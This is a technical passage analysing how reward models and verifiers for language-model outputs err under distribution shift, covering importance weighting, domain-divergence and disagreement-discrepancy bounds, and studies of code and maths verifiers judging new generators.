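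| Task and policy | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (mean of three seeds) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

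The method performed better in every row, by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow one on chat. It also performed better when a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, provided the labels and the final judgements, with 70.4% after three rounds compared with 57.0%. The added time was modest, with three rounds taking 653 minutes instead of 549. Computing each new set of weights took about ten minutes.

### What produced the gain

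The improvement is real, but importance weighting probably caused little of it. The language-model experiments combined relative and flattened weights in one formula:

(w/(0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001

The formula limits the ratio to 10 before applying the power, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Without that limit, a log-weight of 100 would still become a factor of only about 1.1. The formula doesn't limit small weights, but even a log-weight of −100 gives a factor of 0.90. If the log-weights had a standard deviation of 100, the power alone would still leave an effective sample size of 99%. Setting η = 0.001 moves the training data to an intermediate distribution a thousandth of the way from the old policy to the new one. The retrained reward model was therefore nearly the same as an unweighted one, and the inconsistency argument applies to it almost unchanged.

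Ackermann and colleagues justify η = 0.001 by saying that it roughly gives the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens, since their chatbot replies have 106 tokens. But the geometric mean over 106 tokens requires η = 1/106, or about 0.009, and the mean over both replies in a pair requires about 0.005.

They also tried other values, running each for two rounds with one seed. If weighting were responsible for the gain, stronger weights should have a consistent effect.

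| η | α | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 72.2% |
| Standard training | | 64.4% |

The win rate shows no trend with η. At η = 0.03, a log-weight of 100 becomes a factor of 20, so the weights could have made a substantial difference, but the win rate was slightly lower than with almost uniform weights. The missing control is η = 0, which would retrain the reward model on the same schedule without weights.

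Another set of runs, also with one seed each, separates the effects of some of the other changes. Standard training reached 59.6%, and resetting the optimiser and value function raised that only to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method gave 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference thus accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with two rounds and of the 12.1 gained with three.

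The fair comparison depends on training length. Standard training and the three-round method each ran for 300,000 samples and the two-round method ran for 200,000, but Ackermann and colleagues don't give the length of the run that only moved the reference. Retraining the reward model added 1.1 points if that run used 200,000 samples, or 4.2 if it used 300,000. In the main experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a single seed can't establish a difference of either size.

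Any remaining gain could also have come from retraining itself. A policy that has learned to exploit one reward model's mistakes may do less well against a second with somewhat different mistakes, even if both learned from the same data. Weakening the KL penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

The paper's toy experiment is better evidence for weighting, because it used raw weights. The policy chose points in a square, and the true reward was a bumpy function of position. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent all the bumps. It ranked points accurately near the starting policy and less accurately as the policy moved away. Retraining with weights made it accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible, while standard training stalled. Shimodaira's result favours weighting under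 these conditions, where the model class was too small to represent the true reward and the starting policy covered most of a two-dimensional square. With language models, the model class is far larger and each weight is a product over hundreds of tokens.

### When to reweight

Weighting is worth trying if the verifier still makes mistakes on old solutions after longer training and with a larger model, and if the weights leave an effective sample size of at least about 1,000. That threshold is a rough judgement, and a smaller sample could be enough for a simple verifier. If a large verifier already fits all its reliable labels, unweighted training is the better default. When developers use weights, they should keep training short or penalise large parameters, and train an unweighted verifier in the same way for comparison.

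For the 1-nat checkpoint, raw weights leave the equivalent of 1,350 labels, so the developers can try them. To compare the two verifiers, they could set aside 2,000 of the old solutions and weight each verifier's mistakes on them. These solutions are equivalent to about 270 labels, which gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for an error rate of 1%. The test would detect an improvement from 25% to 5%, like the one in the division table, but not one from 1.5% to 1%.

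At a drift of 3 nats, raw weights leave only 25 effective labels, too few for training. Flattening the weights with η = 0.58 raises the effective sample size to about 1,350 but leaves a drift of roughly 0.5 nats between the weighted data and the checkpoint. Flattened weights are a reasonable choice if the verifier is clearly misspecified, but we can't use the old labels to confirm that they helped, because testing on the checkpoint's distribution still requires raw weights.

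For the 10-nat checkpoint, the same effective sample size requires η = 0.32 and leaves a drift of 4.7 nats. More than half of that checkpoint's outputs have weights above 10,000, so the old data contain almost nothing like them. The developers should not reweight for this checkpoint, and any retraining should use solutions it wrote.

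## Bounding the error without new labels

The old labels are almost useless for the 10-nat checkpoint, but unlabelled solutions from it are easy to generate. The developers can sample thousands of them and compare how verifiers behave on these and on the old solutions. Several results use this comparison to derive an upper bound on err_Q(h). Unlike bounds based on importance weights, these bounds don't require either policy's token probabilities.

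### The divergence bound

For two verifiers h and h′, let P(h ≠ h′) be the probability that they give different verdicts on an old output, and Q(h ≠ h′) the same probability for a current output. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the domain divergence as

D(P, Q) = 2 × the largest value of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H

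It ranges from 0 to 2. Let h* be the verifier in H with the smallest sum of errors on P and Q, so that λ = err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*). Then every verifier h in H satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ D(P, Q) + λ

The proof takes four steps:

1. If h is wrong on a current output, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. Both verifiers are in H, so by the definition of D, Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½ D(P, Q).
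3. Two verifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).
4. Combining these gives err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ D(P, Q) + err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

Suppose H contains only the two verifiers from the earlier table of divisions, one that accepts all divisions and one that rejects them all. They disagree on 10% of old solutions and 30% of current ones, so half the divergence is 20%. The rejecting verifier's errors on old and current solutions are 8% and 5%, which sum to 13%. The accepting verifier's errors are 2% and 25%, which sum to 27%, so λ is the smaller sum, 13%. The bound on the accepting verifier's error on current solutions is therefore 2% + 20% + 13% = 35%, while its true error is 25%.

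The proof does not assume covariate shift, so the bound still holds if the graders' standards change. However, λ grows because no single verifier can satisfy both the old and new standards.

### The joint error

Developers can't show that λ is small using only old labels and unlabelled outputs. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, estimating λ takes labels from the new distribution, and anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. To show that λ is below 2%, developers would have to find a good verifier and measure its error on labelled outputs from Q, and they could use the same labels to measure err_Q(h) directly.

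If the verifier is a large network, it can probably represent a rule that works for both policies, which would make λ small, but a more flexible class also has a larger divergence. If H contains only a verifier that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, the two always disagree under both policies, so the divergence is zero, but λ is large. If H contains every possible rule, λ is zero (unless the labels are partly random), but half the divergence equals the total variation distance. Under the normal assumption, that distance was 52%, 78% and 97% for the three checkpoints, so the bounds are 53%, 79% and 98%. Even the first is worse than the 27% from the weights.

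*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. The paper states this bound for any class H, but the bound holds only if the true rule is in H. Otherwise the earlier example of odd and even points contradicts it, because a threshold verifier can be perfect on P and always wrong on Q despite the tiny divergence. If the true rule is in H, the replacement doesn't help, because λ is already zero under covariate shift.

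### Scores and other losses

Many verifiers return a score, and developers may care how far it is from the right value. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the bound to such cases. Write L_P(h, h′) for the average loss between the outputs of h and h′ under P, and similarly for Q. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(P, Q) = the largest value of |L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H

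For accept-or-reject verdicts, this is half the domain divergence. Let h_P and h_Q be the best verifiers in H for each distribution. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

L_Q(h, y) ≤ L_Q(h_Q, y) + L_P(h, h_P) + L_P(h_P, h_Q) + disc(P, Q)

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. First, under Q, the loss between h and the labels is at most the loss between h and h_Q plus the loss between h_Q and the labels. Measuring the loss between h and h_Q under P instead of Q changes it by at most disc(P, Q). The second use of the inequality bounds this loss under P by L_P(h, h_P) + L_P(h_P, h_Q).

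The absolute difference between a score and its target meets both conditions. Squared error breaks the triangle inequality, and the logarithmic loss that developers usually train with isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

This version is tighter when some error is unavoidable. Suppose graders disagree so often that the best verifier has a 5% error on both policies, and h is that verifier. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is then 15% plus half the divergence, because λ adds the 5% error once for each policy. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 5% plus half the divergence. In the division example, both bounds are 35%. The bound of Mansour and colleagues still includes h_Q and its error, which nobody can calculate without current labels.

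### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

The divergence, at least, doesn't depend on labels. To estimate it, developers mix equal numbers of old and current outputs and train a classifier to tell which policy wrote each one. If the classifier's error on held-out outputs is ε, the estimate is

D(P, Q) ≈ 2 × (1 − 2ε)

A classifier that guesses has an error of 50%, which gives a divergence of 0. An error of 3% gives 2 × (1 − 0.06) = 1.88. Half of that is 0.94, so for a verifier with a 1% error on old outputs, the bound is 95% even if λ is zero. The bound would fall to 5% only if the classifier were right no more than 52% of the time.

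The estimate is exact for the sample only if the classifier is the best one available whose decisions match the disagreements between some pair of verifiers in H. Finding the best is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, as Ben-David and colleagues note, so a classifier trained within H gives only a lower limit on the divergence. A poor classifier is therefore no evidence that the two policies are close. The theorem also adds a correction for sample size:

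4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

where d is the VC dimension of H and m is the number of unlabelled outputs from each policy. With m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, it adds 19 percentage points for d = 1 and 57 for d = 10.

Ben-David and colleagues tried the estimate on Amazon reviews, using linear models to judge whether a review was positive. They trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on clothing. Product types with larger estimated distances from clothing also gave higher test errors, but for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above 50%. The estimate worked for ranking the product types, and they didn't treat it as a numerical limit on the error.

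Language models are easier to tell apart than product types. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of several models to the same prompts. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. Among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, it identified the right one 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The results for pairs convert directly into divergences:

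| Outputs to tell apart | Accuracy | Half the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the five chat models | 97.2–99.9% | 94% to nearly 100% |
| Base and instruction-trained versions of one Qwen model | 96.8% | 94% |
| Two sizes of instruction-trained Qwen model | 63.1–85.5% | 26–71% |
| One Llama model with two sampling methods | 50.0–59.6% | 0–19% |

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reviews later studies and likewise finds that the model that wrote a text can often be identified from the text. If a team replaces its policy with another company's model, this form of the bound will therefore almost certainly be vacuous. The bound could be lower for mathematics, because different models' solutions to the same problem may have more in common than their responses to the general chat requests that Sun and colleagues used.

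None of those pairs consists of a policy and a slightly later checkpoint of it. For such a pair, the developers don't need to train a classifier, because they know both policies' token probabilities. The best possible rule is to attribute an output to the later checkpoint if its weight w is above 1. Under the normal assumption, this rule is right 76% of the time for the 1-nat checkpoint, 89% for the 3-nat one and 99% for the 10-nat one. These accuracies correspond to the total variation distances above.

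### Differences that the verifier ignores

Such a classifier can greatly overstate the divergence in the theorem. Suppose the current policy opens every solution with "Certainly" and is otherwise identical to the old one. A classifier can then separate old and current solutions perfectly, so the estimated divergence is 2. But if the opening word doesn't affect the output of any verifier in H, each pair of verifiers disagrees equally often on old and current solutions, and the true divergence is zero.

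Much of what identifies a language model has little to do with whether its answers are correct. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier that identifies which model wrote a response lost little accuracy when they shuffled the words of each response. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that, for the five chat models, the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time on shuffled text, a simple model that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5%, and formatting marks alone gave 73.1%. These signals survive shuffling, but nobody could tell from a shuffled proof whether the original was valid. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the responses, so the models differ in content as well as wording.

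Developers can get a more relevant estimate by training the classifier on the verifier's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before the verdict. If H is the set of linear rules that could replace the verifier's final step from features to verdict, differences that don't show up in the features can't affect the divergence. But a verifier built from a language model probably keeps a lot of information about style in its features, so the estimate may still be high.

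The theorem also takes the largest difference over all pairs of verifiers in H, including absurd ones. A large network could represent one verifier that rejects every solution opening with "Certainly" and another that accepts them all, and that pair alone maximizes the divergence. But the proof uses only h and h*. The developers already have h, and h* should at least agree with most of the old labels.

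### Searching for a second verifier

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep h fixed and search for a single alternative. They define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)

If y* is the true labelling rule for both policies, then by definition

err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + Δ(h, y*)

Nobody knows y* on the current outputs, so the method looks for a second verifier, called the critic, whose discrepancy with h is at least as large:

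1. Set aside n_P labelled old outputs and n_Q unlabelled current outputs for the final measurement.
2. On other outputs, train a critic h′ to give the same verdict as h on old outputs and the opposite verdict on current ones.
3. Repeat this from several starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out outputs.
4. Compute the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption about the critic is true:

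err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ)/(2 n_P n_Q))

The first two terms on the right are the values measured on the outputs from step 1. Rejectron runs a similar search but uses the disagreement to decide which outputs to refuse, rather than to compute a bound.

Suppose the developers set aside 2,000 labelled old solutions and 10,000 unlabelled ones from the 10-nat checkpoint. The best critic disagrees with their verifier on 1% of the old solutions and 12% of the new ones. With δ = 5%, the bound is 1% + 11% + 5.6%, or about 18%, compared with 98% using total variation. More unlabelled solutions would hardly reduce the last term, because nearly all of it comes from having only 2,000 labelled old solutions.

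The result depends on the assumption that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this is equivalent to the bound itself, so developers can confirm it only with current labels. They argue for the assumption on the grounds that the critic h′ was chosen to make h look bad and the true labels y* weren't. The critic should therefore find labels at least as bad for h as the true ones, unless the true rule is too complicated for any critic to imitate. This argument is reasonable for ordinary drift, but much less so for a policy trained to get high scores from h, because such training favours outputs that h wrongly accepts.

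The assumption can also fail without any such training. In the division example, the only possible critic for the accepting verifier is the rejecting one. They disagree on 30% of current solutions and 10% of old ones, so the bound is 2% + (30% − 10%) = 22%, which is below the true error of 25%. The critic can't separate divisions that need a check from those that already have one, so it can't represent a rule that would raise the bound as much as the true rule would. The older bound was 35% because it includes λ.

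Allowing a wider range of critics makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound. An unrestricted critic would disagree with h exactly where w is above 1, and Δ would be the total variation distance. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, whose input is either the classifier's internal features or only its logits (the raw class scores that determine its answer).

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) modifies the search to handle overlap between the two distributions. When both policies write the same kind of solution, the original method trains the critic to agree with h on the old examples and disagree on the new ones, which makes the critic needlessly pessimistic. *ODD* first trains a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones, then weights each current output's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the output is new.

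They compared the two methods on a large set of image benchmarks and one set of online comments, with δ = 1%. These are the results for models trained without any attempt to align the two distributions:

| Method | Average gap between bound and true error | Cases in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 28 points | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, logits | 15 points | 98.9% |
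| Mishra and Liu, features | 25 points | 98.9% |
| Mishra and Liu, logits | 12 points | 93.4% |

The bounds are informative, but a 12-point gap is wide for confirming an error of 1%. The overlap-aware method with logits also failed in 6.6% of cases, well above the allowed 1%. Older methods that only estimate the error came closer on average but underestimated it far more often. The best of them in Rosenfeld and Garg's own comparison had an average gap of 7 points but underestimated the error in 70% of cases.

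The logit results probably don't carry over to verifiers. An image classifier with 100 classes has 100 logits, but many verifiers produce a single score. A linear critic given only this score can only move the acceptance threshold or reverse the verdicts. If a new kind of mistake gets a score of 0.99, as correct old solutions do, every critic that accepts those solutions also accepts the mistake, and the bound doesn't account for it. Developers should therefore give the critic the internal features, even though this makes the bound looser.

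The critic should also be trained thoroughly, because a weak critic makes the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines a weakness in the losses used for this training, which is that minimising the loss need not maximise the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data. This weakness is called Bayes inconsistency.

Mishra and Liu also assume that where the distributions overlap, h contributes no more error under Q than under P. Drift can easily violate this. In the division example, both policies write unchecked divisions, but the share rose from 2% to 25%, and the accepting verifier is wrong on all of them. In practice, the soft weighting reduces the effect of this violation. These solutions have a weight w of 12.5, so in a sample with equal numbers of old and new solutions, the probability that one of them is new is 12.5/13.5, or 93%.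 Training therefore still rewards the critic almost fully for disagreeing on them. When a classifier can tell the policies apart almost perfectly, these probabilities are close to 1 for nearly every current output, and the two methods are almost the same.

### Making the two policies look alike

Developers can try to remove the divergence through training instead of measuring it. If the verifier's features have the same distribution for both policies, no rule that uses only those features can distinguish the policies. The divergence is then zero, and the bound becomes err_P(h) + λ.

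*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts a reward model to new text without new preference labels, using a method called DIAL. DIAL adds two outputs to a language model. One predicts the reward and is trained on old human preferences. The other estimates the Wasserstein distance between the features of old and new text, which is the smallest average distance one set of features would have to move to match the other. The language model is trained to reduce this distance while still predicting the old preferences. With only English preference labels, DIAL raised average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese from 62.1% to 66.1%.

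Wu and Choudhury also used the method during reinforcement learning, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy for 20 passes over 227 prompts from XSTest. XSTest is a set of questions that sound harmful but sometimes aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused. After each pass, they sampled one response per prompt and realigned the reward model using the old preferences and the new responses. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better in the final evaluation. No control gave the reward model the same extra training on old preferences without the alignment, so some of the gain may come from that training. The task was also small, and its labels were simple.

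The theory behind DIAL assumes that the learned reward r is K-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most K for each unit of distance between outputs. For a pair of responses, the error is σ(r(worse) − r(better)), where σ is the function that converts a difference in reward into a probability. Wu and Choudhury state that

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ K × W₁(P, Q)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. The theorem places no condition on the true reward, but the proof needs one. Which response counts as "better" depends on the true reward, and the proof drops this order when it treats the error as a smooth function of any two responses. It therefore tacitly assumes that a small change to the responses doesn't change which one is better.

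Correctness violates that assumption. Suppose the reward model gives the correct one of two old solutions a reward 4 points higher, so its error on the pair is 1.8%. The current policy writes the same two solutions with one digit changed in each, which moves each by a distance of 0.01 and swaps which one is correct. With K = 4, the bound is 1.8% + 2% = 3.8%, but the reward model still prefers the version of the solution that used to be correct, so its actual error is about 98%. The inequality would hold if the distance matched better responses with better ones and worse with worse, but calculating that distance requires labels for the current outputs.

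Zhao and colleagues show that alignment can itself cause failures of this kind. In their example, old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have the label 1. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have the label 1. A rule that accepts everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set. Adding 1 to every old input and subtracting 1 from every new one aligns the two sets exactly on the interval from 0 to 1, but their labels are then opposite at every point. Any rule's error rates on the two sets now add up to 1, so alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1.

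They also prove a general lower limit, which applies when the labels differ more between the policies than the features do:

err_P(h) + err_Q(h) ≥ ½ (JS(labels) − JS(features))²

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure related to KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the policy's accuracy has risen from 30% to 80% and the feature distributions match perfectly, the label distance is 0.437 and the feature distance is 0, so the two errors must add up to at least 9.6%.

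Zhao and colleagues note that their lower bound isn't always the tightest, and a simpler argument gives a much higher one here. If the features match, the verifier accepts the same share of solutions from both policies. An accurate verifier would accept about 30% of the old solutions and about 80% of the new ones, so its error rates on the two sets must add up to at least 50%. If its error rate on old solutions is 1%, it accepts at most 31% of the new ones and is wrong on at least 49% of them.

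The same paper includes experiments with three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, whose digit proportions differ. Aligning the features raised accuracy on the new collection for fewer than ten rounds of training. Accuracy on that collection then slowly fell, while accuracy on the old one kept rising.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for DIAL, because a reward model can rank solutions correctly even when its scores are too high or too low overall. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both policies, and the correct solutions are the top 30% of the old ones and the top 80% of the new ones. The scores rank each policy's solutions perfectly, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts exactly the old policy's correct solutions. But the same threshold rejects correct solutions that score between 0.2 and 0.7, which are half of all the new policy's solutions. Alignment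 is therefore less risky when the system only compares solutions to the same problem than when it accepts or rejects each one.

When accuracy has changed a lot, a good verifier's features should differ between the policies. If an answer checker shows that accuracy has risen from 30% to 80%, a verifier with an error of 1% on each policy must accept at most 31% of the old solutions and at least 79% of the new ones. A classifier given only the verifier's features could then tell old solutions from new ones at least 74% of the time. If even the best such classifier does worse, the verifier's error must be above 1% on at least one policy.

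## Comparing the predictions with verifiers tested on new generators

The bounds limit how far a verifier's error can rise, but most are too loose to predict whether it will. Several research groups have measured how the error changes by keeping a verifier fixed and changing the policy, which they usually call the generator. Classical theory best describes generators that were not trained against the verifier, because their outputs are not especially likely to be ones the verifier misjudges.

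As the division example showed, err_Q(h) can rise or fall as Q moves away from P, depending on where the new outputs lie. The two kinds of error can also move in opposite directions, since false acceptances depend only on the incorrect outputs and false rejections only on the correct ones.

Almost any result would be consistent with these predictions, but experiments can show which outcome is common and whether a measure of distance would have predicted it.

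### Code verifiers under three shifts

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested verifiers that judge programs without running them. Language models wrote solutions to competitive programming problems, and the researchers ran each program to find what share of the tests it passed. They then made lists of two to five programs, all by one model for one problem, and the verifier had to pick the only program in each list that passed every test. The lists in the test set are split evenly among the four lengths, so guessing succeeds (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/4 = 32.08% of the time.

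The verifiers trained on 50,000 easy lists from four weak generators with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. "Easy" means that every wrong program failed at least half the tests. The researchers then used four test sets, with problems that didn't appear in training:

- Held-out lists are easy and come from the same weak generators.
- Lists from stronger generators are also easy, but come from larger models in the same four families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters.
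- Harder comparisons come from the weak generators, but the wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests.
- Altered code adds misleading text to the held-out lists, such as a claim that a wrong program is the official reference solution.

The labels always come from running the programs, so all three changes are covariate shift. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for verifiers trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Training rewarded the verifiers for correct picks and left the generators unchanged. Long reasoning means the verifier can generate up to about 16,000 tokens before its verdict.

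| Verifier | Held-out | Stronger generators | Harder comparisons | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, short reasoning | 38.8 | 40.5 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| 7B, short reasoning | 57.7 | 51.8 | 38.6 | 52.2 |
| 7B, long reasoning | 74.8 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| 14B, short reasoning | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.2 | 54.2 |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 83.7 |

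Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained 24 verifiers, using eight recipes at each size, and 23 of them did worse on stronger generators than on held-out lists. Three verifiers built on a different model, Olmo3-7B, also did worse, by 7.5 to 12.1 points. The only verifier that did better, shown in the first row, gained 1.7 points and is only a little better than guessing. Its gain exceeds the published margins of error, but those margins treat all 3,000 lists in a test set as independent, and the lists from stronger generators cover only 151 problems.

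Across the twelve GRPO verifiers (the six in the table and six with intermediate reasoning lengths), accuracy fell by an average of 5.2 points for stronger generators, 10.2 for altered code and 14.1 for harder comparisons. The harder comparisons caused the largest drop even though they came from the same generators as the training data. Measuring drift by comparing the generators' token probabilities would have shown none for the harder comparisons and a lot for the stronger generators, where accuracy fell least. The stronger generators' programs were also longer, averaging 287 tokens compared with 208 in training.

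Measuring the divergence between whole lists doesn't solve the problem. The KL divergence is infinite for the harder comparisons, because no training list contained a wrong program that passed more than half the tests. It is practically infinite for altered code, because the weak generators would hardly ever have added such claims. But the 14B verifier with long reasoning lost 21 points on the harder comparisons and only 4 on altered code, while five of the twelve verifiers did worse on altered code than on the harder comparisons. A divergence between two sets of programs is the same for every verifier, so it can't predict both orders. The domain divergence has the same limitation for all verifiers in one class H.

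Part of that 21-point loss came from responses with no readable verdict, which counted as wrong. These rose from 2% of the 14B verifier's responses on held-out lists to about 10% on the harder comparisons. Among responses with a verdict, accuracy fell from about 90% to 74%.

A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs caused it, because the new inputs may be harder for any verifier. Venkatkrishna and colleagues provide some evidence on this by training 1.5B verifiers on an equal mixture of all four kinds of list. Compared with training only on easy lists from weak generators, none of the five training methods gained more than 1.1 points on any shifted test set, and the long-reasoning verifier did worse on all three shifted sets. At that size, most of the drop was probably due to difficulty. In the divergence bound, that part belongs to the joint error λ, since even the best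 verifier the training can find makes many mistakes on Q. Larger verifiers might gain more from the mixture.

### Rejecting wrong answers from stronger generators

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies related to verifier errors, cites a much larger effect. It reports that a verifier rejects a smaller share of wrong answers as the generator gets stronger. Its figures come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and cover one verifier judging two generators on mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

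The full study paired 15 models as both generators and verifiers. They were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. The verifiers were prompted to reason about a solution and then judge it correct or incorrect, without seeing the right answer. Because they were general models with no special training as verifiers, there is no training distribution P, and the study compares one Q with another.

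Stronger generators tend to fail on harder problems, which could produce the effect by itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured rejection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They used one wrong solution per generator for each problem and averaged over eight random choices. This design also removes any effect of the share of correct outputs.

The rejection rate fell as generators got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. Verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions in most pairings, and close to 100% for the strongest generators. The same pattern appeared with different prompts, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and two verifiers that reason at length, though the rejection rate fell less for those two.

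Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes lead them to reject correct solutions. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite false rejection rates of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

To explain the falling rejection rate, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors (self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers). Stronger generators made fewer of these errors. A typical wrong solution from a strong generator misses a case early and then reasons consistently from that mistake, so a verifier that looks for inconsistencies does not detect the error.

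Covariate shift can account for this without any change in the verifier. Suppose the verifier rejects 90% of wrong solutions that contain a surface error and 10% of those that don't. It will then reject 68% of a generator's wrong solutions if 72.5% of them contain a surface error, and 17% if only about 9% do. Label shift can't account for it, because the rejection rate would have stayed at 68%.

The verifier's total error can fall at the same time. Suppose the weaker generator is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and the verifier accepts 90% of the weaker generator's correct solutions and 98% of the stronger one's. With the measured rejection rates, the verifier's total error is 23% on the weaker generator and 10% on the stronger one. But it is nearly useless as a filter for the stronger generator, where it reduces the share of wrong solutions only from 10% to 8.6%, compared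 with a reduction from 60% to 35% for the weaker one.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o filtered 64 solutions to each problem. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering reduced the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The gains were largest for weak to medium generators. For strong generators, the gains were at most about 10 points, and replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter verifier made little difference.

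### Why the two studies differ

Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that the small drop in accuracy they found on stronger generators contrasts with these results. Their test design probably explains much of the difference. Every wrong program in the lists from stronger generators failed at least half the tests, which excludes many of the subtle mistakes that strong generators tend to make. The harder comparisons included subtle mistakes again without changing the generators, and accuracy fell much further. Together, the studies suggest that a verifier's accuracy depends more on the kind of mistake than on which model made it.

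The task in *Aletheia* also differs, because the verifier can rely on exactly one program being correct and only has to pick the best. A uniformly lenient verifier can still do that well, but it will fail when it has to accept or reject each solution separately.

The results are therefore consistent with the predictions that error depends on where the new outputs fall and that false acceptances and false rejections can move in opposite directions. The studies don't test whether error generally rises with divergence, because neither measured the divergence between its generators. That divergence would probably be close to the maximum for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, because classifiers easily tell different models' texts apart. The bound would then be vacuous, so it would be consistent with a rejection rate of either 68% or 17%.

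### Separating unfamiliar mistakes from harder ones

Mohsin and colleagues tried to isolate distribution shift by keeping the software issues fixed and changing only the source of the incorrect repairs. Their verifier is a test written by a model, which they rewarded during training for tests that caught artificially broken patches. The table gives the percentage of incorrect repairs that the tests rejected.

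| Source of the incorrect repairs | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of artificial fault used in training | 72 | 91 |
| Other kinds of artificial fault | 64 | 84 |
| Faults written by a model not used in training | 58 | 79 |
| Real mistakes by other systems | 51 | 74 |

They attribute the decline to distribution shift because the issues stayed the same. But the rejection rate of the untrained verifier, which was never trained on the artificial faults, also fell, by 21 points compared with 17 for the trained one. Some of the decline must therefore come from mistakes that are harder to catch. Whether distribution shift also contributes depends on the measure. The trained verifier's lead grows from 19 points to 23, which suggests it does not, but training eliminates a smaller share of the untrained verifier's misses, 47% compared with 68% before.

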